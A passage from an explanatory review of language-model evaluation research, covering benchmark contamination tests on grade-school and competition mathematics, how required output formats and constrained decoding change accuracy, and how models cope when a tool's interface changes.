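Another approach is to write a new test of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems written by people without help from a language model. None of them rephrases a GSM8K problem, so a bad paraphrase can't explain a lower score on GSM1k than on GSM8K, though harder problems could.

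Much of the work therefore went into matching the difficulty. The writers saw three GSM8K examples and had to produce a problem with a set number of steps. Independent solvers then attempted each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any they disagreed on, about a third of the original 2,108. The team also discarded problems until the answer sizes matched those in GSM8K, because language models make more mistakes with larger numbers.

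People could barely tell GSM1k problems from GSM8K problems. When asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five, they were right 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, also scored about the same on both tests. This is a reasonable control but not a very sensitive one, because models this weak probably had little accuracy to lose.

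The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, whereas the leading models of mid-2024, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. With tests of this size, the standard error of a gap is at most 2 points. The largest gap among many models will be partly luck, but a consistent pattern across a family is harder to explain by chance. Marking doesn't seem to explain the pattern either, because the findings changed little when people extracted badly formatted answers by hand for some models.

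Zhang and colleagues then looked for a more direct sign of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, assuming that models assign higher probability to text they were trained on. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger score gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This supports memorisation as one cause of the gaps, but the correlation is weak. Squaring it suggests that the probabilities account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in the ranking of the gaps.

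Contamination does not always inflate a score. The Llemma models, whose developers published the training data and found a few GSM8K problems in it, scored almost the same on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Even models that scored much lower on GSM1k had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is over 25 times its size.

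The leading models showed no gap, but they may have seen GSM8K and been able to solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that the company kept the test out of the training data for just one model.

### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, stayed closer to the original problems. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In some runs they changed only names, such as the names of people, foods and places. This is close to rephrasing, because the quantities and the answer stay the same. Changing the numbers creates a new problem that the same method solves.

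When only the names changed, the models' original scores were near the middle of their scores on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered the scores more. With both changes and eight worked examples in the prompt, Phi-2 fell from 53 to 41.4 per cent and Phi-3.5-mini from 88 to 82.1, but GPT-4o only from 95 to 94.9. If the models had relied on the exact wording, new names should have lowered their scores more. The larger drop from new numbers could come from memorised answers or from mistakes in arithmetic.

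ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* disputed both the strength of the evidence and its interpretation. Each original score comes from only 100 problems, so the standard error for a model that gets 88 right is about 3.2 points, and a drop of 5.9 points could be due to chance. Under Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

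Even that count is doubtful, because two of the four significant results seem to rest on a copying error. They concern the base versions of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In the table that Mirzadeh and colleagues published, each base model has exactly the same score and standard deviation on the new problems as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the original problems differ by 17 points for Gemma and 13 for Llama. On the other hand, Fisher's test does not account for the new problems being derived from the originals, so it could miss a real effect that a paired analysis would find.

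The critics also found that at least one template made the arithmetic harder. The original problem has a total of 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. The 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, but one template isn't enough to establish how much arithmetic matters across all 100.

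Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper, accepting that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions but rejecting those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understands a problem should either solve or fail every version in which only the names differ, so any variation is a sign of faulty reasoning. They also found that 98.3 per cent of the equations Gemma2-9B wrote for the new problems were correct, compared with 98.9 per cent for the originals.

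The reply is reasonable as a definition of an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't establish memorisation. A model can be inconsistent on problems it has never seen. The small difference in arithmetic also adds up over several steps. With four equations per problem, those two rates would raise the failure rate on the new versions by about 2 percentage points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models. Their statistical model gives each of the 100 templates its own difficulty, so it uses the link between a problem and its variants. They found significant changes for eight of the 20 models before correcting for multiple tests. Chance alone would produce about one, so there is probably a real effect, but in far fewer models than the original paper suggested.

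They also confirmed that numbers in the new problems tend to be larger than in the originals. After they adjusted for this, the change in score was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They then changed the worked examples in the prompt, either by rewording the solutions or by asking for a short program that another program would run. For five of the eight models, the difference between old and new problems was not significant with any of these prompts. The test questions hadn't changed, so a model that had simply memorised the answers should have kept its advantage, although an effect can lose significance without disappearing.

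The models failed for different reasons. Phi-2's score did not drop significantly when it wrote programs, which suggests that its difficulty was with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B left many answers empty when the format of the examples changed. Gemma2-9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned from the training data.

### Training problems and test problems

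*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides something closer to a control. It starts with 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, taking 164 from the official training portion and 115 from the test portion. Mathematically trained annotators wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still solves the simple version, which usually changes only the numbers, but fails on the hard version, where the change looks just as small. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so neither is a rephrasing.

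The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 18 models tested. The prompts contained no worked examples, and the models could reason step by step but not use tools.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
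| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

Averaged over all 18 models, the simple change lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on problems from the training portion but by only 0.1 on those from the test portion. The most extreme case was MetaMath-13B, which fell from 32.3 to 7.3 per cent on training problems but rose from 5.2 to 7.8 per cent on test problems. Larger numbers or stricter marking would probably have affected both portions, so familiarity with the training problems is the most likely explanation. Without MetaMath-13B, the average drops are 3.0 and 0.3 points, so the effect was modest for most models. This is evidence of memorisation but not of cheating, because training on the official training portion is allowed.

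The hard changes caused much larger drops, but Huang and colleagues designed them to require more difficult mathematics. On average, the models scored 16.8 points lower on the hard version than on the simple version for training problems, and 18.1 points lower for test problems. If memory of particular problems caused most of this drop, the drop should have been larger for the training problems. A habit of applying familiar methods where they don't work could still affect both sets of problems equally.

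Individual wrong answers give some evidence of that habit. In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table, and the probability that they are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are chosen in order and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12, but it could have made that mistake by misreading the question.

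An error is stronger evidence of memorisation when the model gives the quantity that the original problem asked for, although the new one asks for something else. Huang and colleagues found such answers even though the original question wasn't in the prompt. After inspecting 20 errors, they attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's mistakes and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorisation. The sample is small, and the judgement is partly subjective.

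These scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, not current ones. The 2026 reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic reran only the older open-weight models, all with fewer than 30 billion parameters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and concludes that they handle elementary arithmetic robustly. But its main results concern irrelevant clauses, so they don't establish whether new names and numbers still lower scores.

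### A contaminated model can pass

A contaminated model can also keep its accuracy when the test is reworded. Suppose its training data contains 20 paraphrases of the shop problem, each followed by 111. The model may learn to connect 12 boxes, 8 euros and 15 euros with 111 in almost any wording. It will then probably answer a twenty-first paraphrase correctly, so a rephrasing check will show no drop. The check becomes less able to detect contamination as the paraphrases in the training data become more varied.

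Developers may not notice such paraphrases in their data. They often remove test items by searching for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark, and a thorough paraphrase has few of these. Zhang and colleagues mention a second method, which compares numerical representations of the texts. It could catch some paraphrases, but it would need a threshold loose enough to match them and strict enough to keep ordinary word problems in the data.

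Changing the numbers would expose a model that had learned only the answer 111, but not one that had trained on the same problem with many different numbers and so knew the procedure. Newly written problems are a better test for that second model, because they may need a different procedure. If it solves those too, it has probably learned to do this kind of arithmetic, and the contamination matters less for what the score is supposed to measure.

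One model in the GSM1k study, Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, may be a case of indirect contamination. It had one of the largest gaps between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores, yet it assigned a relatively low probability to the text of the GSM8K test. Its training used a second model to score individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this passed on the correct steps for GSM8K problems without the problems themselves. They didn't confirm this or test the model on paraphrases. If they are right, searching the training data for the test's wording would have missed the leak, and a test that changed only the wording might have missed it too.

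## Does a required output format affect the answer?

A required output format can change the content of a model's answer as well as its layout, but the size of the effect depends on the format. Recent commercial models lost little or no accuracy when they had to return a JSON object with one field for the working and one for the answer. One of these models lost 36 percentage points on hard mathematics when it had to fill in a long nested schema, mostly because its responses reached the length limit. A score can also fall because the marking program can't read the answers, even if they are just as good.

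### Parsing, fitting the schema and being correct

Software that uses a model's response needs it to parse, meaning that a program can read it as JSON or whatever format is required. The response must also fit the schema, with the right fields in the right places, and its content must be correct. For example, if the shop problem requires the total in a field named `amount_due` inside another field named `invoice`, the response must put the gold answer, 111, in that field.

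| Response | Parses | Fits the schema | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `The total is 111 euros.` | No | No | Yes |
| `{"total": 111}` | Yes | No | Yes |
| `{"invoice": {"amount_due": 96}}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"invoice": {"amount_due": 111}}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A marking program that looks only for `amount_due` would reject all of the top three responses, although only `{"invoice": {"amount_due": 96}}` contains a calculation error.

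Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, recorded schema compliance and correctness separately for three very small models, with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 1,000 short artificial problems, such as working out how many balls are left in a box. When the prompt requested JSON without enforcing it, 61.5 per cent of responses fitted the schema and 19.7 per cent had the right answer. Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, raised schema compliance to 100 per cent but lowered the share of right answers to 11.0 per cent.

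Whether that counts as a loss depends on the purpose. The share of responses that both fitted the schema and were correct was 12.0 per cent without constrained decoding and 11.0 per cent with it, because many of the right answers given without it were in unusable JSON. For software that needs a usable object, the two methods were therefore about equally good. But constrained decoding made errors much harder to notice. The share of responses that fitted the schema but were wrong rose from 49.5 to 88.9 per cent, so a developer who monitored only the format would have seen a large improvement.

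### When a parser failure looks like a reasoning failure

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, measured how far a score can move when only the formatting instructions around a question change. The index is the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy across the formats tested:

FSI = max A_f − min A_f,

where A_f is accuracy with format f. A companion index does the same for parseability, the share of responses from which the marking program can extract an answer. Four models answered 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks in five formats: the bare answer, JSON, labelled fields, labelled fields between delimiters, and working followed by an answer.

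| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in parseability |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.763 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.024 | 0.003 |

Phi-4's result is largely due to a formatting error. The JSON instructions ruled out Markdown, a simple markup language, but 85.3 per cent of Phi-4's responses began with a Markdown code fence, the row of backticks that marks the start of program code. The marking program could read only 2.8 per cent of the responses and scored 0.7 per cent as correct. Phi-4 failed to follow the instruction, but this doesn't show how well it can answer the questions.

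Across all 140 combinations of model, benchmark and format, accuracy and parseability had a correlation of 0.825. Part of this correlation is automatic, because an unreadable response counts as wrong. Mehta capped every response at 24 tokens, which leaves almost no space for working, so some responses may have been unreadable only because they were unfinished. Qwen2.5-72B's range of 0.024 may be mostly noise, because chance widens any range.

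Strict marking can account for part of the apparent loss in accuracy from a required format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, first marked 500 competition mathematics problems with a program that extracted each answer and compared it with the gold answer. By that measure, requiring a structured format lowered scores by 10.1 points on average. They then had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, judge whether each response was mathematically equivalent to the gold answer, and the loss shrank to 6.6 points. The program had, for example, rejected "10%" where the gold answer was 10, and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it was "3,5,7". The judge overturned 3.3 per cent of the program's verdicts on free text as too strict, compared with 10.5 per cent on Markdown.

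### How constrained decoding can change the content

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Constrained decoding sets the probability of the invalid ones to zero and scales up the rest:

p_c(x_t | x_<t, G) ∝ p(x_t | x_<t) × 1[x_t is valid under G].

Here x_t is the next token, x_<t is the text so far, and G is the grammar that defines the format. The bracketed term is 1 for a valid token and 0 for an invalid one, and ∝ means the remaining probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

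Suppose the schema for the shop problem accepts only a number, and the model has written `{"total": `. It gives a probability of 0.6 to `12`, because it is about to write the sum 12 × 8 + 15. It gives 0.3 to `111` and 0.1 to `96`. All three are numbers, so the decoder blocks none of them. If the model picks `12`, it then gives 0.95 to a multiplication sign, 0.03 to the closing bracket and 0.02 to the digit 0. A number can't contain a multiplication sign, so the decoder blocks it and scales the other two up to 0.6 and 0.4. The result is `{"total": 12}` or `{"total": 120}`, both of which fit the schema but give the wrong total.

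The decoder went wrong because it looked only one token ahead. An ideal method would compare whole responses by keeping the model's own probability for each valid response and discarding the invalid ones. If the model always closes the bracket after 111, 96 or 120, the valid responses have these probabilities:

| Response | Model's own probability | Token-by-token blocking | Comparing whole responses |
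|---|---|---|---|
| `{"total": 111}` | 0.300 | 30 per cent | 70 per cent |
| `{"total": 96}` | 0.100 | 10 per cent | 23 per cent |
| `{"total": 12}` | 0.018 | 36 per cent | 4 per cent |
| `{"total": 120}` | 0.012 | 24 per cent | 3 per cent |

Nobody can list every possible response in practice, so researchers have developed ways to approximate the ideal method. In this example, a simpler remedy would be to add a text field before `total` where the model could write out its calculation.

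Constrained decoding can change the content of a response that would have been in the right format anyway. Ray gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 meeting requests and required it to return an object with the title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. Every response fitted the schema with or without constrained decoding, but constrained decoding reduced the share with the right details from 91.5 to 48.0 per cent. In 102 of the 104 constrained responses that were wrong, the only error was the duration. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute booking, which a calendar program would accept.

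### The dispute over *Let Me Speak Freely?*

The argument about whether formats harm reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The paper tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, on three tasks: grade-school mathematics, joining the last letters of several names, and tracking objects through a series of swaps. Stricter formats generally gave lower scores, and the researchers concluded that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability.

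Some of the largest losses that Tam and colleagues report have a more ordinary explanation. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a JSON mode meant to guarantee valid JSON but no particular schema. On the letters task, every response in this mode put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Claude 3 Haiku solved 87.0 per cent of the grade-school problems when the prompt only requested JSON, and 23.4 per cent when it also specified the fields. About 60 per cent of Haiku's JSON responses on that benchmark had parsing errors, which probably explain much of the drop. Tam and colleagues argue that such errors weren't the main cause overall, because Llama 3 8B had almost none on the letters task and still lost 38 points.

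.txt, a company that sells structured-generation software, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, on 20 November 2024. Its chief executive co-wrote Outlines, a library for constrained decoding (AI Engineer, *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*, 2024). The company therefore had a commercial interest in the outcome, but its criticisms are easy to check. Kurt pointed out that the free-text and structured prompts differed. One structured prompt told the model to use "the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or giving a schema.

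Kurt also re-marked Llama 3 8B's free-text responses to the letters task. A strict text pattern scored them at 35 per cent, the language model that Tam and colleagues used to extract answers scored them at 57, and a broader set of patterns scored them at 61. The responses were identical each time, so the 26-point range came from the marking.

When Kurt reran the tasks with better prompts, constrained decoding scored 1 to 4 points higher than unstructured generation on all three. The 4-point gain was on the letters task, which has only 150 questions, so it amounts to six answers. Castillo (2024) noticed in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* that the "unstructured" prompts for two of the tasks also requested JSON. On those two tasks, Kurt therefore tested the effect of constrained decoding on a model already trying to write JSON, but not the effect of requesting JSON.

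Castillo wrote proper free-text prompts and reran both versions. For Llama 3 8B, structured responses were still about as good as free text or slightly better. For GPT-4o mini, the two were close on grade-school mathematics and the letters task, but free text did better on the swaps task. Without worked examples in the prompt, the model scored 95.1 per cent on swaps with free text and 89.8 per cent with a schema and constrained decoding. With three worked examples, it scored 92.7 and 65.9 per cent. So Tam and colleagues found a real effect in some models and tasks, but their prompts and marking made it look larger and more general than it was.

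### The request and the decoder

Lee and colleagues separated the request for a format from the blocking of tokens to find out which part of the process lowers accuracy. They define the format tax as accuracy with free text minus accuracy with a required format. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, each with a section for the reasoning and one for the answer. Ten models answered competition mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. The table gives the average change in accuracy over the three benchmarks, in percentage points, with the models' optional hidden reasoning switched off.

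| Model | Free-text accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
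| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the top six models, which are open-weight, requesting a format lowered accuracy by 4.2 points on average, and enforcing it with constrained decoding lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Across 144 combinations of model, benchmark, format and decoding method, accuracy was significantly worse in 72 and significantly better in 4 by McNemar's test. If formats made no difference, about seven comparisons would be significant by chance, split roughly evenly between gains and losses, so chance could account for the four gains but not for so many losses.

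These comparisons aren't independent, because each free-text run served as the baseline for eight of them. The models ran at temperature 1.0 and answered each question once per version, so a baseline could score high by chance and make all eight comparisons look like losses. That could easily distort the result for one model on one benchmark, but it can't plausibly explain the average loss across 18 baselines.

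The same sampling affects another of their figures. Without constrained decoding, the open-weight models gave wrong answers in a structured format to 24.1 per cent of the questions they had answered correctly in free text. Overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many other answers must have changed from wrong to right, and some of the changes in both directions will be noise.

Enforcing the format with constrained decoding didn't improve the answers, but it raised the share of responses that fitted the format from 55.7 to 92.2 per cent. The accuracy figures don't reflect this gain because they count a right answer even if its format is wrong. A company that feeds the responses straight into other software would probably still be better off using constrained decoding.

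Three of the four commercial models scored no worse on average when the researchers requested a format without enforcing it. GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost about as much as the open-weight models. GPT-5.4 nano improved on the logic puzzles in every format, apparently because the reasoning field led it to work through the clues more reliably. But its mathematics score fell by 59 points when constrained decoding enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of calculating. With enforced JSON, its mathematics score rose by 2 points, so it may have been trained on enforced JSON but not on other enforced formats.

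Requiring a format tends to shorten the models' written reasoning. For the open-weight models, 71 per cent of the structured responses were shorter than the free-text ones, and correct answers most often became incorrect when the length changed a great deal. Harder questions also produce longer and more variable responses, so the change in length may not be what causes the errors. In a more direct test, the models answered in free text and converted the answer to the required format in a second step. This significantly improved accuracy over doing both at once in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two.

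### A control with equally detailed prose

A prompt that requires a format is usually longer than one that doesn't, and it may demand more work. Lee and colleagues didn't control for this. Fan (2026) did, in *Capacity, Not Format*, by adding a prose version of the format instructions. The JSON version required the model to restate the problem, rate its difficulty, list every known quantity, describe a strategy and its pitfalls, check each step, and suggest another method. The prose version required the same things under plain headings instead of in JSON. A third version told the model only to think step by step and give a number.

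The test was 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Scores are averages of three runs, in per cent.

| Model | Short instruction | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 8.0 points when it had to give all the extra detail in prose and another 28.2 when the detail had to be in JSON. Fan attributes the second loss to the format and theorizes that reasoning and formatting compete for a model's limited capacity.

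For Haiku, much of that loss has a simpler cause, which is that responses were cut off at 2,048 tokens. Haiku's JSON responses hit this limit 49 per cent of the time, and 45 of those 49 were wrong. Haiku must have got nearly all of the other 51 right to score 52.5 per cent, although these were probably the easier problems. When Fan raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the score rose to 81.7 per cent. At 8,192 tokens it was 84.0 per cent, and only 2 per cent of responses were cut off.

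The prose control therefore matches the JSON version in content but not in length, because JSON adds field names, quotation marks and brackets to every item. With a higher token limit, Haiku scored higher in JSON than it had in detailed prose with the 2,048-token limit. Fan doesn't report a prose run with the higher limit, so it is unclear how much JSON itself lowers the score, if at all.

Fan reports no parsing failures, but the scoring method hid unfinished responses. When the program couldn't read the JSON, it took the last number in the response as the answer, and in an unfinished response that number might come from an intermediate step. Fan classifies 20 of the 35 Haiku failures examined as missing reasoning, but some of that reasoning may be missing only because the response was cut off.

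GPT-4o mini is better evidence for Fan's theory. None of its responses hit the limit, and its JSON score rose only from 34 to 36 per cent when the limit quadrupled. Something other than the limit must therefore cause the 19-point gap between its prose and JSON scores.

Fan also had the models solve the problem in ordinary text before putting the solution into JSON. Haiku scored 54.3 per cent when it reasoned inside the detailed schema and 82.0 when it reasoned first, while GPT-4o mini went from 37.4 to 56.7. Fan calculates that reasoning first recovered 80 per cent of Haiku's loss and 87 per cent of GPT-4o mini's. But the JSON in the reasoning-first version was also much shorter, with a restatement, a list of steps and an answer. In a separate experiment with no free text beforehand, Haiku scored 90.3 per cent and GPT-4o mini 58.3 using a schema with just one reasoning field and one answer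 field, so the shorter schema could account for the whole recovery.

Giving the model a place to reason before it answers seems to matter. GPT-4o scored 58.7 per cent with a reasoning field and an answer field, but only 17.0 per cent with an answer field alone.

Sonnet's stability is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated the detailed JSON test as part of another experiment, Sonnet scored 60 and 63 per cent, down from 93. Its scores with the short instruction and the simpler schemas did not change. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. That may be right, but if the change lowered scores only with the detailed schema, the updated system was sensitive to the schema.

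### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that requesting JSON raised Haiku 4.5's mathematics score by about a point, but Fan found that it lowered the score by 36 points. Both studies used problems from the MATH benchmark but differed in most other ways.

| | Lee and colleagues | Fan's main test |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500, of mixed difficulty | 100, of the hardest level |
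| Fields in the schema | Reasoning and answer | 25 kinds, some repeated for each quantity or step |
| Limit on the response | 8,192 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Marking | A language model judges equivalence | The extracted number must match exactly |
| Free-text score | 91.8 | 88.7 |
| Change with JSON requested | +1.1 | −36.2 |

In Fan's other experiments, replacing the 25 kinds of field with two removed Haiku's loss on the same 100 problems with the same marking, so harder problems and stricter marking can't explain the loss by themselves. Keeping the detailed schema but raising the limit to 8,192 tokens also removed most of it. Haiku's loss came from combining a schema that requires a long response with a token limit too low for one. The marking may have added a little to the loss by reading a stray number from an unfinished response, but a lenient judge would presumably also have rejected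 a response that never reached its answer.

The two papers also differ over stronger models. Fan argues that they seem unaffected only because the tests are too easy for them, and cites Claude Opus 4.7. With JSON, its score fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent on 133 problems from the AIME competition, and by 4.0 points on 198 GPQA questions. On AIME, it missed ten problems that it had solved without JSON and solved three that it had missed. Neither drop is statistically significant on its own. The two combined are significant (p = 0.024), but Fan labels that analysis exploratory. Opus 4.7 may do slightly worse on hard problems when it has to use JSON, but a larger test would be needed to confirm it.

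In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used causal inference to test whether the format itself causes the differences in scores. By the usual measures, GPT-4o's scores on eight reasoning tasks rose, fell or stayed the same. They then compared possible explanations, including that the instruction's wording affects response quality, that the output format does, and that neither does. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In three of the other five, the causes were mixed and depended on the specific instructions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

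That is good evidence against a general penalty for structured output, at least for GPT-4o, but it doesn't rule out a loss under harsher conditions. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o scored about the same with and without JSON on grade-school problems, but scored 12 points lower with the detailed schema on the hardest MATH problems.

### Tasks other than calculation

A strict format can help when the answer has to come from a fixed list. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode substantially improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. They suggest that narrowing the possible answers prevents some errors.

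The choice between formats can matter more than the choice between structured and free text. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) had 13 open-weight models extract items such as names from text and return them as JSON, XML or simple label-value pairs. Changing the format moved F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false items, by 2 to 46 points. The best format varied with the model and the dataset, so they recommend using a small sample to choose it.

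A required format can also lower the quality of writing. Lee and colleagues had a language model grade 500 pieces of writing on various topics, in free text and in LaTeX. Qwen3-32B's average quality score was 56.7 per cent in free text and 49.9 per cent in LaTeX. The markup itself might have lowered the score, so the researchers removed it and had the remaining prose graded, but the loss was just as large.

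A required format can change what a model chooses when a question has no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used open requests such as "Name a tree." The models' choices became slightly more conventional in a structured format. Average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when considered individually, all towards the most common answer.

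### Field descriptions as hidden prompts

A schema often includes a short description of each field. The model reads these descriptions along with the prompt, though developers may think of them as documentation. If the shop problem's `amount_due` field has the description "cost of the goods, excluding delivery", the model has conflicting instructions, because the correct answer to the question is 111 but the field requires 96.

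*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) tested which instruction models follow when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) conflicts with a field description in the output format. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, for example a conclusion followed by a reason. The four categories had nonsense names such as "tomil" and "varek", so the models could learn what they meant only from the definitions. In the conflict test, the system prompt contained the correct definitions, but the field description assigned them to the wrong categories.

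| Model, without extended reasoning | Correct definitions in the system prompt only | Wrong definitions added to the schema |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.6 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 73.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.5 | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.8 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 93.3 |

Guessing would give 25 per cent, so Haiku, at 7.1 per cent, was mostly following the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 also lost more than a quarter of its accuracy, and letting it reason at a medium level hardly helped. Each model sorted the messages five times, but there were only 48 messages, so the small changes for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 could be noise, though the large changes for the other models could not.

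The layout of the schema also mattered. When Lin put the correct definitions in the schema and added a required reasoning field before the category, accuracy rose by 15 to 24 points in every model that had room to improve. Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.6 points without extended reasoning and 17.5 with medium extended reasoning.

A tester who wants to change only the format should keep the field descriptions word for word and check that the new layout leaves the same space for reasoning before the answer. The tester should also take care when renaming fields, because `amount_due` may suggest a different quantity from `total`. Renaming a tool's arguments can cause similar problems. Without these precautions, the reformatted item may contain a new instruction, and a lower score could mean that the model followed it.

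## Can a model use a tool after its interface changes?

Models can usually still use a tool after a developer renames its fields or changes its date format, provided the documentation is accurate. They do worse when given extra tools, false documentation, or a familiar tool that now does a different job.

### A booking call and its variants

A tool is a program that other software can run at a language model's request. For each tool, the model receives a description of what the tool does and an argument schema, which lists the fields to fill in and the type of value each one takes. The model then writes a call that names one tool and gives a value for each field. The surrounding software checks the call, runs the tool and passes the result back to the model.

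Suppose an office has a tool called `book_room`, and a user wants a room for six people on 3 November 2026 at 2 pm.

| Change to the interface | Correct call |
|---|---|
| None | `book_room {"date": "2026-11-03", "start_time": "14:00", "people": 6}` |
| `people` becomes `party_size` | `book_room {"date": "2026-11-03", "start_time": "14:00", "party_size": 6}` |
| Dates now start with the day | `book_room {"date": "03/11/2026", "start_time": "14:00", "people": 6}` |
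| Date and time move inside a `slot` field | `book_room {"slot": {"date": "2026-11-03", "start_time": "14:00"}, "people": 6}` |
| A new tool, `hold_room`, keeps a room free for 30 minutes | The original call |

The booking tool does the same job in every row. Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, call this kind of change interface drift. They write an interface as I = (d, s, C), where d is the description, s is the schema and C is the set of tools that the model can see. A separate operator changes each part, and together they make one combined change:

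Δ = δ_C ∘ δ_s ∘ δ_d.

The operators apply from right to left, so the description changes first, then the schema, then the set of tools. Because no operator changes what the tool does, a tester can apply one at a time to find which part of the interface causes the model's errors.

### Translating the marking rule

The marking rule has to change with the schema, as it did for the renamed `total` field in the shop problem. The gold answer for a tool test is often a whole call, and if that call still contains the old name `people`, a model that ignored the new schema would get full marks.

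Chattopadhyay and colleagues rewrite the gold call in the new schema before comparing it with the model's call. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, instead translate the model's call back into the old names before running the tool. This lets the tester keep the original tool and check its real effects. But the translator must reject old names. If it passes them through unchanged, a call that uses the old name `people` will still work and the test will miss the mistake.

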